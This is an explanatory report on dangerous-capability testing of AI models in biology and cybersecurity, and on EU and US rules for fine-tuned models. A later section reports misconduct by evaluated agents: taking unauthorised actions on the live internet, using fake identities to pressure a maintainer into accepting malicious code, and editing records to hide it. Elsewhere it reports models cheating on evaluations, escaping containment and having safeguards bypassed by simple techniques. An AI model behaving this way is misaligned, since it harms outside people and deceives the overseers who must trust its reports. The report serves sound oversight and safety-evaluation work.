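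LabWorkBench and TroubleshootingBench both test whether a model can work out how a laboratory procedure led to a particular result. OpenAI lists LabWorkBench among its tests of useful abilities, where it treats scores as a measure of the product's quality, and TroubleshootingBench among its tests for hazards, where it treats them as a measure of possible severe harm. It calls the abilities on the two lists "related but distinct", but a model that gets better at explaining why an experiment failed can give that explanation to any user, including one who intends harm.

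The 7.4-point gain on LabWorkBench is therefore evidence about hazard as well as a selling point. The model also improved in the kind of skill where AI had lagged. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to test the worst case, that model remained furthest behind human experts in practical troubleshooting.

MedChemBench, a medicinal chemistry benchmark, covers predicting whether a molecule is toxic and planning how to make it. Drug developers predict toxicity to avoid it, but someone looking for a poison could use the same prediction. OpenAI trained the June model to be better at medicinal chemistry, yet none of that model's six hazard tests, or the eight for GPT-Rosalind-6, is about chemistry. The most relevant published measurement of the specialist model's chemical skill is therefore MedChemBench, which is listed as a test of useful abilities. The gain on it was only 2.4 points, which is mildly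 reassuring.

The June model improved at general laboratory work but got worse at virology troubleshooting, so a developer who chooses the training data carefully can separate the two kinds of skill, at least slightly. A company therefore could not skip the hazard tests and rely on its product benchmarks alone.

OpenAI has since added tests of scientific usefulness to its hazard assessments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two examples from the card for GPT-6.2 Astra. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the other, it invents new methods for computational biology, which OpenAI grades for accuracy and novelty. A drug company would want a high score on both tests, but OpenAI treats them as hazard tests because it thinks scientific creativity could open up dangerous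 lines of research that are hard to anticipate.

### A base model that is already High

OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology before specialising it. The base model had outscored every expert on SecureBio's written questions, though its results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. OpenAI claimed that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was more capable in biology, but still treated it as High and judged it to be below Critical.

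As with GPT-5.6-Cyber, the category could only have risen to Critical. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a model is Critical in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could, when connected to laboratory equipment, make a threat from start to finish without human help. Four of the June tests cover knowledge and troubleshooting, which help to show whether a model is High but reveal little about whether it could help an expert create something new. The protein and DNA tests come closer to measuring that ability.

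OpenAI took a shortcut in the other categories. It found that the June specialist was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. For AI self-improvement, it relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 because the added training data was about biology. This approach is reasonable when a specialist's training is narrow and the base model's assessment is recent. It would be harder to defend if the biology training also involved long programming tasks, as work in genomics often does.

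Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released on November 17, bear more directly on the Critical definition. According to OpenAI's account, which Turner quotes, two leading pandemic scientists used simple, open-ended prompts to try to draw ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel. However, the prompts imitated an attacker without specialist knowledge, and the Critical definition is about experts, so the scientists may not have found the most that the model could do for an expert.

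A company called Sequitur Research tested the other half of the definition. It asked the model to plan and run several weeks of work on harmless organisms in a simulated, well-equipped laboratory, including handling samples and recovering from mistakes, with no human guidance after the start. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for what would be concerning in this test, so even if the model did very well, OpenAI would have to decide afterwards what the result meant.

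The specialist's marginal risk also depends on what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on a virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. That was roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and on the most specialised questions, so SecureBio saw no clear jump in ability. The scores exclude questions that the model refused to answer, so an ordinary user would get less help than the scores suggest.

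### Novices with a model in the laboratory

All of these tests score a model's answers. A person trying to cause harm would also need materials, equipment and manual skill, and would have to recognise when the model's advice was wrong. Most written questions also make interpreting ordinary results look easier than it is. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, points out that working scientists deal with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas existing benchmarks often use the tidy charts and images that scientists select for publication. OpenAI built a benchmark of 100 routine tasks to correct for this, but the model still receives data that somebody else collected.

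Trials with human participants come closer to measuring risk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest set. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models outperformed them on three.

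The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, perhaps because people ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. A better model might therefore help a novice less than expected from its test scores. This gap could shrink as people get used to working with AI, which would increase uplift without any change to the model.

Results from the laboratory are much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the 153-person trial mentioned at the beginning, in which AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed practical work. The trial was well designed. The researchers randomly assigned half the novices to use language models and half to use the internet, and registered their plan before participants started. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts,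 to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the work of reverse genetics, a set of techniques for studying viruses by producing them from genetic material. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, helped fund the trial and was consulted on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

With about 76 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only large effects. If half of the internet group completed a task, about 72% of the AI group would have had to complete it for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The trial would probably have missed an improvement from 50% to 60%, which could matter to a biosecurity official.

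The trial predates GPT-Rosalind, and repeating it with that model would be slightly odd because it would test novices, who aren't supposed to have access. OpenAI limits the model to qualified scientists and institutions, so the person most likely to misuse it is a trained biologist with an approved account. A more informative trial would measure what the fine-tuning adds for people with access, by giving one group of biologists GPT-Rosalind and another group the general model it came from, then comparing their work on harmless laboratory tasks.

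Hands-on skill may also become less of a barrier. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, and Turner notes that the study doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work there. If such laboratories spread, however, a model's score on written tests would better predict what its user could achieve, since less would depend on the user's practical skill.

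### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has widened access in stages. In May, it opened the model to vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). In September, it made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide and said they would get each new Rosalind model on release, which now means GPT-Rosalind-6. In October, two weeks before GPT-Rosalind-6 came out, it added sponsored access for university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*).

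For the June model, OpenAI says it checks that an applicant does legitimate research with a public benefit, has a believable use for the model and can control who uses it. Applicants outside government also go through business verification. Once approved, a customer must restrict the model to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI monitors use with automated classifiers and, in some cases, specialist reviewers, and it can withdraw access. As with trusted access for its security models, the effectiveness of these controls depends largely on whether OpenAI can detect a dishonest person working at a legitimate organisation.

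OpenAI also chose not to block the specialist model's answers automatically as they are written, although it does this for its flagship models. A harmful answer could therefore reach the user before any reviewer sees it. Late detection is less damaging here than in computer security, where a working exploit can do harm within minutes. Someone with dangerous biological advice still has to obtain materials and do weeks or months of laboratory work. OpenAI or the person's employer could intervene during that time, but only if the monitoring had caught the conversation.

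Without automatic blocking, the model's own refusals matter more. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it found that such refusals can disappear without the developer noticing. One test consists of requests to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, even with OpenAI's automatic biological filters switched off. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI sent updated versions a week later. With the filters off, the new model refused every request.

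SecureBio warned that OpenAI may switch such filters off for trusted customers, which would leave the model's refusals as the remaining barrier. Specialist training that deliberately reduces refusals in biology could easily remove some that OpenAI meant to keep. An external evaluator should therefore test each Rosalind model in the form customers receive, and the tests should include requests that even an approved virologist should never need to make.

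## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: government testing of models anyone can fine-tune

An external evaluator can test the version of GPT-Rosalind that customers receive because OpenAI controls that version. The developer of an open-weight model tests one version and publishes its parameters, but other people can then train specialised versions that the developer never sees.

In 2026, government institutes tested Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, two strong open-weight models from Chinese companies. A test of a published model can quickly become a poor guide to what people can make from it, as Z.ai's models show.

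### The same model with more training

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, finished assessing it on July 8. CAISI (2026) found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

Five weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base as GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training", the training a developer does after a model has learned from a huge amount of general text. Z.ai reports that this post-training more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

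Z.ai calls the new ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model on cyber tasks. The size of the gain apparently surprised the company, which is a reason to measure gains after training instead of trying to predict them.

CAISI may have assessed GLM-5.2 accurately and still learned little about what further training could add. Z.ai had advantages that most people who download a model lack, including the staff and training system that produced it. But GLM-5.2's parameters were public throughout, so another well-funded group could have attempted similar training without telling anyone.

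### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its parameters by July 27. CAISI and the UK's AISI published a joint assessment of the model on July 23.

The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) relies mainly on two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and records how far a model gets with each one, from triggering the flaw to taking control. In The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

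| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for intermediate steps, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The difference equals only about three tasks, but Kimi K3 also got further into the simulated network than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average.

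Refusals probably don't explain the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the tests, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore cleaner than many between a specialist model and its base model.

Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10% and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. But the simulation had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the goal. UK AISI / CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once given initial access.

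The institutes called their findings preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting setup restricted which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They also limited each attack on the network to 100 million tokens. AISI has found elsewhere that raising such limits changes the measured ability. Someone running a downloaded model can set whatever limit they can afford.

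The assessment describes no fine-tuning of Kimi K3, so its scores are for the model roughly as Moonshot offered it. OpenAI, by contrast, fine-tuned gpt-oss to test its worst-case capabilities before releasing it. Kimi K3's score of zero for running arbitrary code is an especially weak forecast of what a fine-tuned version could do, because the model reached earlier stages of exploitation and further training could reward that progress. Z.ai's extra training brought its largest gains in the later stages, where Kimi K3 failed.

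In October, AISI reported that filtering dangerous data from the training sets of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. A similar cyber test would fine-tune the model on practice exercises with a fixed budget and then repeat the original tests. The institutes would need the parameters well before release, since four days is too short for a serious attempt.

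### GLM-5.3: a delay, then a test

Z.ai gave trusted partners access to GLM-5.3 on August 14 and delayed the public release of its parameters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a temporary guardrail that allowed two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners before a licence let anyone use the 320-billion-parameter model. CAISI published its assessment after those two weeks.

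| Model | Release | Government assessment |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Parameters public on June 16 | CAISI finished 22 days later |
| Kimi K3 | Available from July 16, parameters due by July 27 | UK AISI / CAISI published on July 23 |
| GLM-5.3 | Partners only from August 14, parameters due two weeks later | CAISI published on September 17, nearly three weeks after that date |

According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI's main finding was that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Its release therefore raised the baseline for measuring marginal risk. But a ranking of published models can't show how much stronger any of them would become with specialist training.

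Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, compares GLM-5.3's results with those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

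Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its analysis supports its own policy of restricting access. Its finding that GLM-5.3 is strong is still credible because CAISI and the Japanese institute found the same. Its conclusion that weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do is harder to assess. Weak safeguards do make a model easier for unskilled criminals to use, but for an open-weight model, most of the increase would probably have come anyway once somebody had trained the refusals away.

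Irregular, which had tested Astra for OpenAI, published results for GLM-5.3 in late October. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it cheated.

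Cheating complicates any comparison between a fine-tuned model and its base. If fine-tuning makes a model better at finding the answer key, its score rises more than its hacking skill improves. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so GLM-5.3 is not unusual. Testers therefore have to read the transcripts, or have software read them, before they treat a higher score as a capability gain.

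### How soon specialised attack models may arrive

In June, a week after GLM-5.2 came out, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the agencies called for a response from whole organisations and society at large.

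GLM-5.3 was released within two months, but it doesn't quite confirm the warning, because Z.ai built it as a general coding model with strong hacking skills and promoted it for defence. Turning it into a specialist attack model would take further training. The people most likely to do that have no reason to announce it, so governments may learn of such a model only from the victims of its attacks.

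Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones give a rough idea of the time available. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had been six to ten months. In October, Barry of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The July and October estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened.

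If a lag of six to seven months continued, an open-weight model would match the original GPT-6 Astra in March or April 2027. Nobody could restrict access to that model as OpenAI does with Astra. The lag could easily change, and equal scores on an index don't guarantee equal skill at every kind of attack. The estimates cover only published models, so a specialised version trained privately could be closer to the frontier.

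### What defenders gain

Open-weight models also help defenders, especially those who can't get into a trusted-access programme or don't want to send their code to another company. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a potentially cheaper way to scan systems for weaknesses. Z.ai released a scanning service called OpenVuln alongside the model.

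Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some had been there for about 40 years. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, though it did worse than Western models on other security tests. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from the model.

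Finding a software flaw protects people only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment on this delay. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Publishing a fix may therefore show attackers where the flaw is, so finding flaws faster helps much less if updates remain slow.

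Who gets access first also matters. Mythos Preview went to defenders first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before criminals had a comparable model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which new AI gives defenders an advantage. Z.ai's delay gave its partners a window of only two weeks, which may be enough to find serious flaws, but many organisations take longer than that to install fixes.

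A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and private systems, because everyone will eventually have a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The argument is right about models already public, but less convincing for models still under development. A delay of a few months is worth having if defenders use the time, and they can learn what to prepare for from tests before release.

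### An evaluation that targeted real people

On July 25, two days after AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, agents in another AISI cyber test began acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve exercises on two simulated networks. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

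Seventeen of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, which is about a fifth of its 43 runs. The nine failures were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the software-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

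AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools; they didn't break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to avoid acting against outsiders, an instruction that had seemed unnecessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

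AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on July 28, up to three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated October 1, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had made three changes:

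- **Internet access.** AISI tightened its network controls and now requires staff to justify giving agents access.
- **Monitoring.** AISI introduced monitoring during each run, designed to flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Test design.** AISI now assumes that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limits in advance what it could do, and checks that the exercise has a legitimate solution.

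The pause mattered because GLM-5.3 came out during it. When only a few institutes can run the most demanding tests, an accident at one of them can leave a gap in testing at an important time. AISI was publishing new cyber results again by December, when Kovacs (2026) reported on its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

In September, AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's tests had shown Astra staying within its task far better than Sol. The results may differ because the tests used different scenarios, which is a good reason not to rely on one developer's tests of conduct when deciding how much freedom to give an agent.

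### Testing with fewer resources

AISI needed about two months, several teams and help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to complete the first phase of its changes. A ten-person company that fine-tunes GLM-5.3 to find flaws in hospital software would have to test both the original and fine-tuned models to measure what its training added. It would have to remove refusals from both, give them hacking tools and let them work unattended, which are much the same conditions under which AISI's agents misbehaved.

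Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers this kind of work and lists small and medium businesses among its intended readers. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, to give it limited permissions and short-lived credentials, and to practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. The advice is sensible, but a small company may have nobody to watch a test overnight.

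Hiring an outside tester doesn't remove the danger. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. In each, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. To check for others, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. A small company could not review nearly that many.

One advantage of an open-weight model for a small tester is that it can run on the company's own computers with no outside connection. The company would have to install the tools in advance, and the test might understate what an attacker with internet access could do. The gap may be small, since browsing hardly helped the cyber version of gpt-oss, but newer models may make better use of the web. The isolation must be physical or very well tested, because OpenAI's models escaped from an environment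 that was supposed to contain them.

Small companies could start with exploit-writing tasks that need only one disconnected machine and can be checked automatically. If the tuned model did little better than its base on enough of these tasks, testing it on a simulated network would probably add more danger than useful information. If it did much better, the company should hand the next stage to a specialist laboratory instead of building a simulated network itself. Government institutes could make the first stage easier by distributing offline tests with the tools already installed and the scoring automated.

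## European and American rules: who must test a modified model, and who should

A ten-person company that fine-tunes GLM-5.3 to find flaws in hospital software probably has no duty under European or American AI law to check whether the training made the model more dangerous. Who must assess a model under these laws depends largely on how much computing power was used to train it, and fine-tuning usually takes very little.

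### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. Providers generally have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for severe dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

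The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the company as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification took more than a third as much computing power as the original training. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same fraction.

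The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives the one-third threshold. The EU has since postponed some of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, but the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on schedule on August 2, 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

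The one-third threshold applies only to companies that modify another developer's model, as the law firm Orrick stresses in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and any systemic-risk duties continue. If GPT-6 Astra counts as a systemic-risk model in the EU, OpenAI has to keep assessing it as it becomes GPT-6 Cyber, however little computing power the training took. An independent company that gave an equally strong open-weight model the same training would have no such duty unless the training exceeded the threshold.

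For fine-tuning services, the guidelines leave open whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model, and suggest that who controls its parameters may be an important factor. On OpenAI's service, the customer supplies the data but OpenAI keeps the parameters. The Commission could therefore treat a customer's fine-tuning job as part of OpenAI's model and hold OpenAI responsible for assessing it. Azure is a harder case because Microsoft hosts models that OpenAI developed.

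A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the testing duties.

### How far fine-tuning falls below the line

The Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating the computing power used to train a large language model:

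Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a company then fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of security exercises.

| | Tokens | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0007% |
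| The Commission's line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33.3% |

The fine-tuning takes about seven millionths of the original computing power. To reach the line, the company would need 50,000 times as much data.

If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at half its theoretical speed, as in the Commission's examples, the fine-tuning would need about 24 chip-hours and cost less than $50. Reaching the threshold would need about 1.2 million chip-hours and cost about $2.4 million.

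Even then, the company would have to document its changes, but it would not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities unless the model had systemic risk for reasons other than its training compute. Adding a third to the original compute brings the total to only 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below 10²⁵.

The threshold is easier to reach when the original model is smaller. By the same method, the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b come to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that would cost about $1.4 million. The attacker imagined in OpenAI's worst-case tests could afford this, but would be unlikely to file the required paperwork.

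When assessing systemic risk, the Commission counts the computing power used to generate non-public training data, including examples the developer discards. Reinforcement fine-tuning presumably adds more to the total, because the model generates many attempts during training. The Commission doesn't count the power used to train a stronger model whose output serves as training data, so a small company can train its model on the output of a far more capable one without getting much closer to the threshold.

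### Does computing power track capability gain?

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It works reasonably well for comparing models trained from scratch, because a model trained with a thousand times as much compute will usually be more capable. It works less well for fine-tuning, because the effect on a particular skill depends heavily on the data, the method and what the base model can almost do already.

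The Kent researchers' models scored higher on security questions after training that used far less computing power than any legal threshold. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 is more informative because the company knew how much computing power it had used and was still surprised by the model's improvement at hacking.

A company could also become a provider without changing a model's hacking ability, for example by using a third of the original computing power to teach it several new languages. A company that spent $50 on making a model markedly better at writing exploits probably would not become one.

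Removing refusals takes even less training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares criteria for regulating developers who modify models, and warns that a threshold based on the amount of fine-tuning data would miss small datasets that still increase risk.

The Commission justifies its line partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, or at least that it is the right company to plan for them. For dangerous capabilities, that is doubtful unless the provider has tested the model by fine-tuning it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

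### The case for a simple line

Regulators have good reasons to use computing power as the criterion anyway. A company can estimate before training starts how much it will use, and therefore whether it will have new duties. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that the criterion is fairly straightforward and easy for companies to apply. If the duties depended on measured capability, a company might have to pay for a dangerous-capability evaluation to find out whether it was required to do one.

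Setting the threshold as a fraction also avoids penalising companies that modify large models. Training on the same data takes more computing power when a model has more parameters, so a fixed threshold would catch some modifications of large models while exempting identical ones on small models. The Commission admits that few modifications may cross its threshold at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It also presents the high threshold as a benefit, because the vast majority of developers can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

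The alternatives also have problems. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* finds that a modifier's revenue or number of employees is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. The cost of a modification is also easy to measure, but companies could manipulate it. A rule for companies that alter a model's safety features targets risk more directly, but it may be too strict and could become outdated as techniques change.

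Regulators could also measure the change in the model itself. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, proposes comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. For dangerous capabilities, comparing capability profiles is much more useful, because a model that learns to answer in a company's house style may change nearly every answer without becoming better at anything.

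The guidelines' underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model, and the one-third computing threshold is only an indication. This leaves the Commission some room to argue that a small but unusually dangerous fine-tuning job had made a company a provider. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they cross that threshold. A company that stayed below it could reasonably argue that it had relied on the Commission's own advice.

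### What the Code of Practice asks for

A provider with systemic-risk duties can show that it meets them by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle" and states that signatories will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art.

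The Code's requirements on elicitation are the most relevant to fine-tuning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluators must use methods that match what likely misusers could do, such as better tools, more computing power during the test, and fine-tuning. Testing only the published version of an open-weight model would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, because an attacker can retrain the model. The Code comes close to requiring the kind of malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss.

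Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators with relevant technical expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access these evaluators should receive, including the model's internal states, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators need that version to measure capability gain.

A signatory does not need an external evaluator if it cannot find a suitable one after reasonable efforts, or if its model has already been shown to be comparably safe to another model. The second exemption could matter for fine-tuned specialist models because, according to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the comparison rests partly on similar benchmark performance. A security model might score the same as its base model on general benchmarks but much higher on exploit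 writing. The exemption would make sense for such a model only if the benchmarks covered the field it was fine-tuned for.

The Code is also vague about the access it requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, and that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

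The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On August 24, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

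### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

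New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed that provision, along with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. A small specialised model trained on a frontier model's output will therefore fall outside the law if its own training stays below 10²⁶ operations.

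| Rule | How it treats fine-tuning | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | An outside modifier normally becomes a provider above one third of the original computing power | Not binding, but the Commission uses them for enforcement |
| California's SB 53 | Adds fine-tuning to the original training when applying the 10²⁶ threshold | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Adds fine-tuning in the same way | In force from January 1, 2027 |

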